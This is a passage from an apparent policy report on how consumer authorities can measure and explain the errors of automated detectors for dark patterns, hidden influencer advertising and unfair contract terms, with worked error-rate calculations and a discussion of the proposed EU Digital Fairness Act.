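A classifier can also reproduce the annotators' habits. In Gui and colleagues' data, 93.7% of the posts that the experts called hidden advertisements mention another account, compared with 12.7% of those they called ordinary. A rule that flagged every post with a mention would catch about 119 of the 127 hidden advertisements and wrongly flag about 54 of the 424 ordinary posts. But the experts could see the mentions too, and presumably took them into account, so the rule may partly be detecting what makes an expert suspicious. For example, the rule would flag an unpaid fan who tags every brand, and that fan would look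 suspicious to an expert too.

One partial remedy is to use posts that influencers have already disclosed as advertising. Gui and colleagues added 592 properly disclosed advertisements to their data and removed the disclosures before giving the posts to the language models. These labels come from the influencers themselves, so they are more reliable than an expert's guess. However, influencers who disclose may write differently from those who hide a payment, so a classifier that does well on disclosed advertisements may do worse on hidden ones.

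An authority can also ask its annotators narrower questions. "Does the caption contain a discount code?" will produce more agreement than "Is this illegal advertising?", and lawyers can combine the answers later. Annotators should also be able to answer "cannot tell". If they are forced to choose, the training data will include guesses recorded as ordinary labels, and the classifier may confidently flag an influencer who took no money.

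### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state instead of through 27 national laws. The proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would keep the directive's general test, its rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and its existing blacklist. It would add more specific rules to the present open tests.

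Article 10, on dark patterns, would forbid any trader to run an interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). This is another open test, and it would be no easier to automate than the current one. But the article also refers to a new part of the blacklist, which names designs that would be unfair in all circumstances. There are ten such designs, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked add-ons and nagging pop-ups (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

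The change would help automated detection more for some of these three practices than for others. A pre-ticked add-on is visible on the page, so software that flagged one would come close to identifying an infringement. Nagging is visible too, but someone would have to decide how many pop-ups count as nagging. For a low-stock message, the authority would no longer have to show a likely effect on the average consumer's decision, but it would still have to show that the number was false. The software's label would therefore stay the same, and an officer would still need the stock records. The proposal also targets fake countdowns, but the directive already bans false deadlines, so less would change for them.

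Article 11 would make the rules for influencers more specific. Influencers would have to disclose the commercial purpose of each communication with the words "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". On online platforms covered by the EU's Digital Services Act, they would have to use the platform's own tool for declaring advertisements. A program can search for two phrases and a platform label far more reliably than it can judge whether "thanks to my friends at" a brand is a clear enough disclosure. Any breach of these rules would automatically count as unfair, so here too there would be no need to consider the average consumer's decision.

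An influencer's disclosure would also have to be clear, prominent and unambiguous, and an official might reasonably doubt that the right word in pale grey under thirty hashtags meets any of these requirements. More importantly, the duty would apply only to people paid to promote products, and the post would still not show whether the influencer was paid. Article 11 might help indirectly, because it would require brands to ensure, by contract or other suitable means, that their influencers comply. An authority could then ask a brand for those contracts and compare them with the posts.

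The proposal would make the law harder to translate into labels in at least one respect. The directive links vulnerability to infirmity, age or credulity, while the proposal would add personal misfortunes and circumstances grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, consider this a useful clarification. This is probably true for a court, but a program that analyses only the page cannot detect whether the reader is bereaved or in debt.

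The Commission could add designs to the new part of the blacklist, or modify those already there, without reopening the law. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist. The power gives authorities that use a detector a reason to store observations such as "add-on ticked in advance" separately from the legal conclusion. When the list changes, lawyers can then revise the link between the two without anyone having to relabel thousands of pages. A single European text would also make it easier for authorities to share labels, although officials could still disagree about the open tests.

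Researchers quoted by the Science Media Center Germany thought the proposal could improve legal certainty if authorities enforced it consistently (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, *Digitalregeln*). Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, calls it too soft on addictive design and personalised advertising. The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not yet taken positions on 12 November, and Meineck still described it as a Commission plan on 2 December. The two institutions may change the articles on dark patterns and influencers before they adopt anything. As drafted, the regulation would apply twelve months after it enters into force, so detectors will have to use the directive's tests for at least another year.

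## Measuring how often a detector is wrong

A team can test its software by running it on pages that people have labelled and counting how often the software and the labels disagree. Early research on dark patterns had less need for such tests because people reviewed what the software found. For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping websites and checked the results by hand. Many newer tools classify pages without that review, so their error rates matter more.

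### An AI agent on 456 data-broker websites

Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) ran one of the most detailed recent tests in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*. Data brokers collect and sell personal information, and Californian law lets people ask a broker what it holds about them. Sun and colleagues built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5 that looked for the request procedure on 456 brokers' websites, explored the forms without submitting them, and reported which of eight dark patterns it found. The task concerns privacy law, but it resembles checking whether a customer can cancel a subscription, because in both cases the evidence is spread over several pages.

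To get labels, the researchers picked 100 of the sites at random. A person in California went through each procedure, recording the screen and stopping just before submission. Two annotators then judged the recordings of 20 sites separately. Their agreement was only 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, which is read like Krippendorff's alpha. After discussing their differences, they reached 0.74 on another 20 sites, and one of them labelled the remaining 60 alone. A second person might therefore have agreed with the agent in some of the cases counted as its errors. The annotators found 14 kinds of dark pattern, but the test kept only the eight that appeared at least 20 times, so it does not measure how the agent handles rare ones.

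The counts in the table follow from the percentages Sun and colleagues report for each pattern. They cover 713 checks, each for one pattern on one site, and exclude failed runs.

| Pattern | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary extra steps | 20 | 1 | 2 | 95% | 91% |
| Distracting elements more prominent than the right control | 21 | 4 | 0 | 84% | 100% |
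| Barriers, such as a demand for government ID | 42 | 4 | 7 | 91% | 86% |
| Links that lead somewhere unexpected | 32 | 2 | 10 | 94% | 76% |
| Instructions in an unrelated place | 28 | 2 | 9 | 93% | 76% |
| Conflicting instructions | 22 | 1 | 9 | 96% | 71% |
| Instructions scattered over many pages | 16 | 10 | 6 | 62% | 73% |
| Hidden information | 17 | 3 | 25 | 85% | 40% |
| All eight | 198 | 27 | 68 | 88% | 74% |

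The agent was right in 87% of the checks, but a program that always answered "no dark pattern" would have been right in 63%. The agent did best when the evidence was on one screen, as with an extra step or a distracting button, and worst when it had to open collapsed sections or remember information from an earlier page. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model loses early observations during long procedures, but they did not test this.

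The agent's precision, meaning the share of its flags that were correct, depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. With only definitions of the eight patterns, its precision was 61%. When the model was also told that it was an auditor, it found more of the dark patterns, but only half of its flags were correct. Adding examples raised precision to 80%. Asking the model to reason step by step raised it to 88%, although this last gain was small enough to be chance. An authority that rewrites its instructions should therefore test the tool again, even if the model is the same.

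The 88% is probably an overestimate. Sun and colleagues took the examples in the agent's instructions from the same 100 sites they tested it on. They removed details that identified the companies, but the agent still had summaries of some of the problems it was supposed to find. They also tried four sets of instructions and chose the one that scored best on those sites. The other 356 sites had no human labels, so the agent's accuracy there is unknown.

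These scores also leave out the procedures that the agent did not finish. The browser software reported a completion rate of 95% on the labelled sites, but a stricter check found 87% there and 79% on the other 356 sites. If the unfinished procedures contain dark patterns as often as the finished ones, the agent's recall falls from 74% to about 65% on the labelled sites. It would be about 59% on the other sites, assuming the agent spotted patterns equally well there.

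Crashes, timeouts and network faults caused 26.7% of the failures. CAPTCHAs and other defences against bots caused 25.8%, and the researchers chose not to bypass them. In 24.4% of failures the agent reached a form but did not reveal all its fields, and in 10.1% it never found the procedure. Another 7.8% involved formats it could not use, such as some PDFs, and 5.1% came from faults in its own planning or output. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, and a newer one might handle the forms better, but better reasoning does not help when a website blocks the agent.

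The failed runs can also include some of the worst sites. If a company buried its procedure so deeply that the agent could not find it, Sun and colleagues recorded a failed run rather than a dark pattern, because the agent might have made a mistake. That is a fair choice for a study, but an authority could have an officer check those sites first.

Low recall distorts estimates of how common a practice is. The agent flagged hidden information in 21.1% of the procedures it completed on the 356 unlabelled sites. On the labelled sites, 85% of such flags were correct, and the agent found 40.5% of the true cases. If the same rates held on the unlabelled sites, the real share there would be about 44% (21.1% × 0.85 ÷ 0.405), more than twice the agent's figure. Sun and colleagues also give 21.1% as the share on the labelled sites, but that appears to be the share the agent flagged, since the share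 calculated from the human labels is about 45%.

The agent cost about $0.52 per site. Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents to select sites for people to examine. This fits the results, because most of the agent's flags were correct but it missed a quarter of the patterns even on sites where it finished.

### Cookie banners, contract terms and shop pages

A detector with high overall accuracy may still wrongly flag a large share of lawful sites. In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) tested a rule-based program for finding dark patterns in cookie banners on 500 websites. Its best reported result was 99% accuracy in detecting banners that do not explain in plain language what cookies are. Because 490 of the 500 sites had this fault, a program that flagged every site would have been 98% accurate. The program caught 489 of the 490 and wrongly flagged two of the ten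 sites that did explain cookies. Its false positive rate was therefore 20%, though ten sites are far too few to estimate the rate precisely. Singh and colleagues concede that the law does not explicitly require such an explanation in all cases, so even a correct flag may not indicate an infringement.

The program was least accurate, at 92%, on banners that disclose no clear legal basis for using people's data, because sites often put that information on other pages. The labelling method may have hidden further errors. One researcher labelled the sites from snapshots the program had taken, and another checked 50 of them. If the program had captured the wrong part of a page, the labeller would have seen the wrong part too.

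Contract terms are easier to test because all the text is available. *Harmful Terms and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes a test on 245 terms from shopping websites, of which 126 were financially unfavourable to customers. Given a description of 22 kinds of unfavourable term, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, caught 96.6% of the unfavourable terms but also flagged 34.4% of the harmless ones. After further training on 244 labelled terms, it caught 92.1% and flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones. Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Text to Trust*, found a similar pattern for unfair terms of service. Models without extra training had high recall, but fully trained ones performed best overall.

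The 2.3% comes from about three wrong flags among 119 harmless terms, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.5% and 7%. The labels also record only whether a term is unfavourable, and an unfavourable term can be lawful. For instance, they cover terms that make customers pay for return shipping, which is often legal.

*Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) reports precision of 91% and recall of 88% for a detector tested on several kinds of website, including shops. Many of its wrong flags were on cookie notices and pushy but legitimate pop-ups. Many of the patterns it missed were several clicks deep, where its crawler did not go. The test used five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the labelled pages into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part has been tested. This makes good use of scarce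 labels, but all the pages come from one collection, so the score does not show how well the detector would work on shops that look different.

### Why a good test score can produce mostly wrong flags

Test sets often contain a larger share of problems than an ordinary market does, since researchers need enough examples to measure recall. This raises precision, and the influencer study by Gui and colleagues can be used to work out by how much. One of the models, Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite, had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.93 on 719 advertisements and 424 ordinary posts. The false positive rate follows from these figures:

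- Correct flags: 0.93 × 719 ≈ 669
- All flags: 669 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 727
- Wrong flags: 727 − 669 = 58
- False positive rate: 58 ÷ 424 ≈ 13.7%

Advertisements made up 63% of that test set. The table applies the same recall and false positive rate to 10,000 posts with different base rates.

| Base rate | Advertisements | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% (as in the test) | 6,290 | 5,850 | 509 | 92% |
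| 30% | 3,000 | 2,790 | 960 | 74% |
| 5% | 500 | 465 | 1,303 | 26% |

At a base rate of 5%, the model still catches 93% of the advertisements, but nearly three out of four flags are against people who were not advertising, because ordinary posts outnumber advertisements by 19 to 1. Gui and colleagues separately report 88% accuracy on ordinary posts, which puts the false positive rate nearer 12%. Rounding probably explains most of the difference, and a 12% rate would still produce 1,140 wrong flags per 10,000 posts.

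The right base rate depends on which posts an authority scans. In the same study, hidden advertisements made up 23% of the posts without a proper disclosure. At that rate, about two thirds of the model's flags would be correct. Registered influencers presumably advertise more than most people, so an authority that scanned everyone who tags a brand would probably find a lower share of hidden advertisements.

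Even a detector with a very low false positive rate can be wrong about many of the sites it flags if what it looks for is rare. Singh and colleagues' program also looked for banners that make visitors pay to refuse cookies. These are so rare that the researchers added European news sites to the test to get 26 examples. The program found 24 of them and wrongly flagged three of the other 474 sites, a false positive rate of 0.6%, so its precision was 89%. If such banners appeared on 1% of websites instead of 5%, as in the test, precision would fall to about 60%.

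All these calculations assume that error rates will be the same in the market as in the test. They may be higher, for example if the market has more borderline cases. In the influencer study, the models did clearly worse on the 95 posts that the experts had disagreed or been unsure about.

Error rates may also improve in use. After the test on contract terms, the trained version of GPT-4o went through 1.9 million terms from 8,979 shopping websites and flagged 10,150, or about 0.5%. If it had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless terms, as it did in the test, it would have produced more than 40,000 wrong flags. Its false positive rate must therefore have been much lower than in the test, probably because most clauses in real contracts look nothing like a hidden charge, whereas the test included harmless terms about money. However, we can't tell from the total how many of the 10,150 flags were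 correct.

### How common are breaches?

An authority has to estimate the base rate of infringements before it can predict a detector's precision, and sweeps are an obvious source for that estimate. In a sweep of 642 traders selling subscriptions, ICPEN (2024), an international network of consumer authorities, found at least one dark pattern at 75.7% of them and two or more at 66.8%. But the FTC (2024) calls these "possible" dark patterns and notes that ICPEN did not report whether any were unlawful, so the base rate of infringements could be far lower than 75.7%.

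A sweep that tests one legal rule gives a more useful figure. The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) reports that 30% of 314 online traders referenced discounts incorrectly during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. These traders had not yet faced a formal decision. The Commission's *Sweeps* page treats the 30% as a minimum, because authorities needed more information in another 30% of cases. Only 40% fully complied, so the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

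The base rate also depends on what an authority screens out before it runs the detector. In the same sweep, 18% of traders used pressure selling, such as countdown timers or claims that stock was running out. More than half of these cases were misleading, which is at least 9% of all traders. Suppose a detector has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. About 47% of its flags will be correct if it runs on all the traders, and about 90% if a simple rule first removes every shop without a timer or a stock message. The 90% figure is optimistic because it depends on the detector making no more mistakes on real timers than on other pages, and a genuine timer looks much like a false one.

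The base rate also depends on whether the authority counts traders or products. In an earlier Black Friday sweep, in 2022, authorities monitored 16,000 products on 176 websites. According to the European Commission, about half of the products carried a discount announcement, and 23% of those announcements clearly broke the rule. About 12% of all products were therefore in violation, but at least 43% of the websites had a violation. An authority that used the website figure to predict the precision of flags on single products would expect far too few false flags.

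A detector that is rarely wrong about individual products can still wrongly flag a large share of traders. If it wrongly flags 1% of lawful discounts, and its errors are independent of each other, a shop with 100 lawful discounts has a 63% chance of receiving at least one flag. A regulator that opened a file on every trader with at least one flag would open files on most large honest shops.

None of these sweeps used a random sample of all traders. ICPEN looked only at subscription services, and the FTC describes the websites and apps as "selected". GPEN (2024), the network of privacy authorities that ran a parallel privacy sweep of 1,010 websites and apps, explains that each authority chose its own focus, such as industries that matched its priorities. The discount sweep concentrated on online retailers selling goods such as cosmetics, fashion, furniture and electrical products, according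 to the Irish authority, the CCPC (2026). The countries' shares of the sample also may not match their shares of the market. Chronicle.lu (2026) reports that Luxembourg's authority monitored 34 shops during the sweep. If all 34 are among the 314, one of the EU's smallest countries supplied more than a tenth of the sample.

Choosing traders in this way helps authorities find breaches, but the breach rate among those traders is usually higher than in the whole market. The ACCC, for example, checked Black Friday advertising in Australia after consumers had reported misleading discounts, and it later went back to some of the traders from its 2024 sweep, according to AAP's *Consumer watchdog chomps down on Black Friday swindlers*. To estimate the rate in its own market, an authority could draw 200 shops at random from a business register and have officers check them by hand. If 20 broke the rule,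 the base rate would probably lie between 6% and 15%.

### When a flag justifies action

A simple rule from decision theory can show whether a precision of 26% is good enough for a letter or a fine. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged trader has broken the law. If the authority acts, it risks harming a lawful trader, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false positive. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* times the cost of a false negative, meaning the harm from leaving a real breach alone. Acting is better when

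*p* > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

Whether an authority should send flagged influencers a letter reminding them of the disclosure rules depends on how much more harm it does to leave a hidden advertisement alone than to send the letter to someone who has done nothing wrong. This ratio is hard to measure. If leaving the advertisement alone does four times as much harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Flags with a precision of 26% exceed it, so the authority could write to all 1,768 flagged influencers, assuming one post each, even though 1,303 of them had not been advertising. If it does twice as much harm, the threshold rises to 33% and the authority should not write to anyone based on a flag alone.

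For a fine, the worse error is instead punishing an innocent trader. If that is 19 times as bad as letting a guilty one go unfined, the threshold is 19 ÷ (19 + 1), or 95%. The influencer model's flags would not meet this even at a base rate of 30%, where 74% of them are correct. Even with a 95% threshold, one fine in twenty would be wrongful if every case only just reached it. The rule is useful for deciding how much more evidence to collect, but it can't replace the legal standard of proof.

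An authority can easily set the threshold too low if it counts only its own costs. An automated letter costs it almost nothing, but the recipient may spend a day searching for contracts or pay a lawyer to reply. The estimated harm of a false positive has to include this burden and the officers' time, because a case opened on a wrong flag delays another one.

The rule needs a probability for each case, but precision is an average over all flags. Many classifiers give each item a confidence score, which could separate strong flags from weak ones, but a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance of a breach. Officers can check a few hundred items with scores around 0.8 and count how many are breaches. If only half are, the authority should treat a score of 0.8 as a probability of 50%. It should repeat the check when the base rate changes, for example when it moves from a sector with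 many complaints to one with few. An officer who reviews the flags will also remove some of the wrong ones before anyone writes to a trader.

### Auditing a detector in use

Error rates measured elsewhere may not hold for the items an authority scans, so it has to measure them again on those items. It needs two random samples, one of flagged items and one of unflagged items. The people who check them should not know which sample an item comes from, since they may otherwise agree with the software out of habit.

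The sample of flagged posts is used to estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct. Suppose the influencer model has screened the 10,000 posts with a base rate of 5%, and officers examine 200 of its 1,768 flags. About 53 of those would be correct, or 26%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. That margin is small enough to show that most of the model's flags are wrong.

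The unflagged sample shows what the detector misses, and it has to be much larger than the flagged one. Only 35 of the 8,232 unflagged posts are advertisements, or one in 235. If officers check 200 of these posts, they have a 43% chance of finding no advertisements and concluding that the detector misses nothing. They can avoid this error with the "rule of three": when a random sample of *n* items contains no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For a sample of 200, that is 1.5%, or some 123 missed advertisements among all the unflagged posts, so recall could be as low as 79%.

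If officers read 1,000 unflagged posts, they would typically find four missed advertisements. This suggests that the detector missed about 33 in all, but the number could plausibly be from 9 to 84, which puts recall between about 85% and 98%. Reading 1,000 posts at two minutes each takes 33 hours. That is a modest amount of time for a tool that an authority relies on all year, but the check would take much longer if officers had to request a contract for each post.

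Officers can reduce the work by checking a larger share of posts where misses are likely. If the classifier gives scores, they might check one in four posts just below the threshold and one in forty of those scoring lower. Each miss they find in the first group then counts as four, and each miss in the second as forty. Without this weighting, the estimate would be wrong, because borderline posts make up a far larger share of the sample than of the market.

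Complaints and past cases cannot replace the random samples. An authority that checks only the flags it pursued will learn how well its officers choose cases, not how often the detector is wrong. If it relies on consumer reports to count missed breaches, it will overlook those that consumers rarely notice, such as a countdown timer that restarts. For practices that can be verified only from the trader's records, the audit also has to check those records for at least part of the sample. Otherwise it measures only whether officers and software draw the same conclusion from the same incomplete evidence.

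### Errors that fall unevenly

An average error rate can hide a group of traders for whom the detector works badly. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 lawful shops, of which 900 use common shop software and 100 are small businesses that built their own pages. It wrongly flags 3% of the first group, or 27 shops, and 23% of the second, or 23 shops. The overall false positive rate is 5%, which may look acceptable, but the small businesses receive 46% of the wrong flags despite being a tenth of the shops. Such a gap is plausible because a classifier learns most from the page layouts it sees most often. A small business is also less likely to have a lawyer who can answer the authority's questions.

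Missed breaches may also be spread unevenly across traders. Half of the data-broker agent's failures came from technical faults or defences against bots. If large traders are more likely to have these defences, an authority that relies on agents will mostly check small traders. Comparing the sizes of traders in completed and failed runs would show whether this is happening.

Error rates can also vary by language. Gui and colleagues tested only English posts, although the influencers came from a Dutch register, so their results do not show how often the models would wrongly flag a Dutch post. Singh and colleagues' program translates other languages into English and then searches for set phrases, such as "cookies are small text files". If the translation of a clear Polish explanation uses different words, the program may report that the explanation is missing.

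Readability scores have a similar problem. The Flesch Reading Ease score, which Singh and colleagues use to identify complicated text, depends on the length of words and sentences and was designed for English. In the 2024 privacy sweep, only 21 of the 26 authorities used it, and GPEN notes that it does not suit all of their languages. Translating a banner first does not solve this, because the program then measures the difficulty of the translation rather than the text visitors read.

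To find such differences, an authority has to sample each group separately. A random sample of 200 flags might contain only eight on Polish pages, which is too few to tell a precision of 40% from one of 80%. If the authority takes 100 flags from each major language and each size of trader, it can compare the groups and weight the results by group size to get the overall precision. It also needs lawful, unflagged items from each group, because precision alone can mislead. If small shops break the rule less often than large ones, a smaller share of the flags on them will be correct even if the detector flags lawful shops of both sizes at the same rate.

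The right fix for a difference in error rates depends on its cause. If the detector was trained on too few pages in a language, more labelled examples may help. If the translation is bad, the authority needs a better translator or a detector that works on the original text. Until the problem is fixed, the authority can require stronger evidence before it acts on flags in that group, or have officers check those traders without the software. Requiring stronger evidence would leave customers who shop in that language less protected, since the authority would miss more of the breaches that affect them.

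## Explaining why an item was flagged

Error rates describe a detector's flags as a group, but someone who has to act on or respond to a single flag also needs to know what in the item caused it. In 2017, for example, the terms of service of Academia.edu, a website for sharing research papers, let the company end the service and the contract at its sole discretion, at any time and without prior notice. Legal experts considered this clause clearly unfair in *Memory networks for consumer protection* (Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues, 2020), a study of unfair contract terms. A program that flagged the clause could explain the flag in several ways, and their usefulness would depend on the reader.

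### What four readers need

A case officer needs to know where to look, so an explanation such as "Sentence 41, no notice period" is enough. If the program points to the wrong sentence, the officer loses a minute.

The trader needs to know what to answer or change. Academia.edu can respond to "you state no grounds for termination", but not to a message that the clause is unfair "with 98.8 percent confidence". US credit law sets a useful standard. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) explains that a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it used, and may not leave out a principal one. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A consumer authority's duty to give reasons comes from other laws.

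A court examines the argument that the words of the clause, read in context, meet the legal test for unfairness. An officer has to write that argument, and its success does not depend on the software unless the authority offers the flag itself as evidence.

An auditor checks whether the tool works as the authority describes, and an explanation of one flag helps little with that. The auditor needs to change the input, rerun the tool and compare the results across many items. O'Shaughnessy also describes US guidance on the models that banks use, which calls for "effective challenge" by critics who are independent of the developers and influential enough to force changes. The guidance advises banks to use several kinds of test because one is rarely enough.

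### Rules and scores that people can read

Suppose an authority gives a contract clause 2 points if it mentions termination, 2 if it contains "sole discretion" and 3 if it contains "without prior notice", and flags any clause with 5 points or more. The Academia.edu clause meets all three conditions and gets 7. The company can redo the sum and see which words to change, and an auditor can test the rule on any contract. The explanation is accurate because it is the same calculation that produced the flag.

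A flag can be wrong even when it comes with an explanation. For example, a clause that lets the customer terminate at any time without prior notice gets 5 points, even though it favours the consumer.

Readable scores can also help an authority choose whom to inspect. Ribas and Bermudez (2022), in *Risk-based regulation for all*, proposed one and tried it on mobile phone complaints to Anatel, the Brazilian telecoms regulator where Ribas works. For each operator in each of 5,570 municipalities, they calculated

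discrepancy = observed complaint rate ÷ expected complaint rate

The expected rate is a weighted average of the operator's rates in other municipalities, usually larger ones nearby. The weights come mostly from a national study of where people go for things like shopping, healthcare and education. If complaints are high across a region, the expected rate is high too, so the score picks out local problems. Ribas and Bermudez used a ratio because a difference would treat 2 complaints against an expected 1 the same as 101 against an expected 100.

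Ranking operators by discrepancy instead of complaint rate changed the order of inspections considerably. In January 2021, one operator in Belford Roxo had the highest discrepancy among the large municipalities but the fifteenth-highest complaint rate. In September, an operator in Rio Branco ranked fifth among the medium-sized municipalities by discrepancy and 234th by complaint rate. An official can explain either result in a sentence, and the operator can dispute the choice of comparison towns.

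Ribas and Bermudez argued that regulators should prefer such methods to machine learning, which they considered harder to explain and prone to errors from limited training data. They called their method objective, but someone has to choose the weights. They compared the two rankings with each other but did not check which led inspectors to more real faults. A high complaint ratio is a reason to read a trader's contract, but it does not explain what is wrong with a clause in it.

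More recent work gives a language model written rules. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, first asked a model to classify contract clauses using only a short official description of each kind of unfair term. The test set had 171 unfair clauses and 179 lawful ones with similar wording. The model caught 95% of the unfair clauses but, judging by its reported precision, also flagged about 74 of the lawful ones. A second model then analysed the mistakes on 480 training clauses and wrote 11 rules. The rules list exceptions before violations, and each includes a "do not apply when" condition. With these rules, the first model corrected 46 of its test classifications but made 9 new errors. The share of lawful termination clauses it wrongly flagged fell from 17.6% to zero.

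For auditors, the most useful part of this method is the record of how many earlier mistakes each rule fixed in training and how many new ones it caused. An authority can revise a rule that causes more mistakes than it fixes without changing the others. But a language model applies the rules, so the rule it cites may not be the one that determined its answer, as Badhe and Tiwari acknowledge.

### Highlighting influential words

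Most learned classifiers don't produce a short list of points that explains a score. Software can instead estimate which words influenced it. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, do this by hiding parts of the text. LIME hides words at random many times and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores. SHAP averages each word's effect over different combinations of the other words.

Suppose a classifier gives the Academia.edu clause a score of 0.94. The score falls to 0.60 without the phrase "without prior notice" and to 0.75 without "at its sole discretion", but only to 0.93 without the company's name. The software would highlight the two phrases. If removing the name had lowered the score to 0.40, an auditor would have learned that the score depended partly on which company was named.

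*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes two standard checks on highlighting. If the highlighted words are sufficient, the classifier should give nearly the same output when it receives only those words. If they are comprehensive, removing them all should lower the score. Neither check is perfect, because a clause with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the score. Hiding one phrase at a time can also mislead. If a clause contains two phrases that are each enough to trigger the flag, removing only one changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

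Different highlighting methods can give different results for the same item, and O'Shaughnessy reports that data scientists have no reliable way to choose between them. Lawyers may also reject the highlights, as the title of *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), a study of European human rights cases, indicates. When they do, the highlights may be wrong about what the classifier used, or they may be accurate and show that the classifier relies on legally irrelevant words, which an auditor would want to know.

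Highlights are most useful to the case officer because they show where in the text to look. They are less useful to the trader, who still has to guess which legal objection the highlighted words are meant to support.

### Legal rationales built into the classifier

Ruggeri and colleagues tried to make a classifier use legal reasons. Legal experts analysed 100 online contracts and wrote lists of rationales for five kinds of unfair clause, including 28 for termination clauses. The Academia.edu clause matched two of these because it stated no grounds for termination and required no notice.

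The researchers stored the rationales in a memory-augmented neural network, a classifier with a separate store of text that it can consult. It worked in four steps:

1. The network compared the clause with every rationale in the store and gave each a weight between 0 and 1.
2. It added the rationales together in proportion to their weights.
3. It joined the result to its representation of the clause.
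4. It used the combination to decide whether the clause was potentially unfair.

In one version, the network had to learn by itself which rationales to use. In the other, the training also penalised it unless the experts' rationales scored clearly higher than the rest.

Ruggeri and colleagues measured detection by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The version trained on the experts' choices scored higher than the older CLAUDETTE classifier on arbitration clauses (0.53 compared with 0.35) and termination clauses (0.67 compared with 0.64), but slightly lower on clauses that let the provider change the contract.

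Its explanations were less impressive. The table shows how often this version used any rationale for an unfair clause, and how often its top choice was correct when it did. The last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common rationale.

| Type of clause | Used a rationale | Top choice correct | Always naming the most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 55% | 74% | 70% |
| Changes to the contract | 87% | 85% | 84% |
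| Content removal | 15% | 38% | 55% |
| Limitation of liability | 17% | 32% | 68% |
| Termination | 99.8% | 39% | 39% |

The network used no rationale for most clauses on liability and content removal, and on termination its top choice was no better than always giving the same answer. Ruggeri and colleagues also report that when the network did use rationales for a liability clause, it included a correct one 84% of the time. That figure overstates how well the network identified the right rationale, because the network typically selected more than half the list at once.

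The rationales were also not necessary for detecting termination clauses. The version that had to learn by itself never used one for these clauses, yet its F1 was 0.664, almost the same as the 0.666 of the version that used them nearly every time. Both versions could classify a clause from its text alone. An officer who saw "no grounds stated" beside a flag would therefore have a useful lead, but could not be sure that this was why the network had flagged the clause.

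The study is now mainly of historical interest, since language models can match a clause to a written reason without a purpose-built network. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) describes work that extended CLAUDETTE's approach to several languages, and a study that linked 100 of TikTok's explanations of its moderation decisions to the relevant clauses in its terms. Both the explanations and the clauses were often so broad that they covered almost anything. A trader learns little from even a correct match if the reason is that vague.

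### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a full paragraph of reasons. Gui and colleagues asked three small models to explain step by step whether each of 1,143 Instagram posts was an advertisement under the Dutch advertising codes, and then to answer yes or no. They tested the models with only the names of the codes, with the full text, and with the full text plus its official explanatory notes.

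Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite had the highest F1, 0.93, with the full text. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano reached 0.92 with only the names, while the older gpt-4.1-nano never exceeded 0.87. On the 95 posts where the human experts disagreed or were unsure, the two better models scored more than 10 points lower, no higher than 0.80.

Two assistants with legal training then checked 420 explanations by these two models, covering 60 posts, for seven types of error. There were 140 explanations at each level of legal information. For each level, the table shows the number of explanations with each error, calculated from the published percentages.

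| Error | Example | Names only | Full text | Text and notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | The reasons mention no article | 112 | 5 | 3 | 28.57% |
| Unclear citation | Article numbers without the code they belong to | 43 | 19 | 25 | 20.71% |
| Misinterpreted law | An article on morality, cited to show that a disclosure is missing | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8.57% |
| Misread cue | A tagged friend, treated as an advertiser | 9 | 12 | 10 | 7.38% |
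| Invented law | An article that does not exist | 9 | 1 | 1 | 2.62% |
| Invented content | A deal with Nike, which the post never mentions | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2.38% |
| Reasons contradict the answer | A business relationship, followed by "not an advertisement" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.24% |

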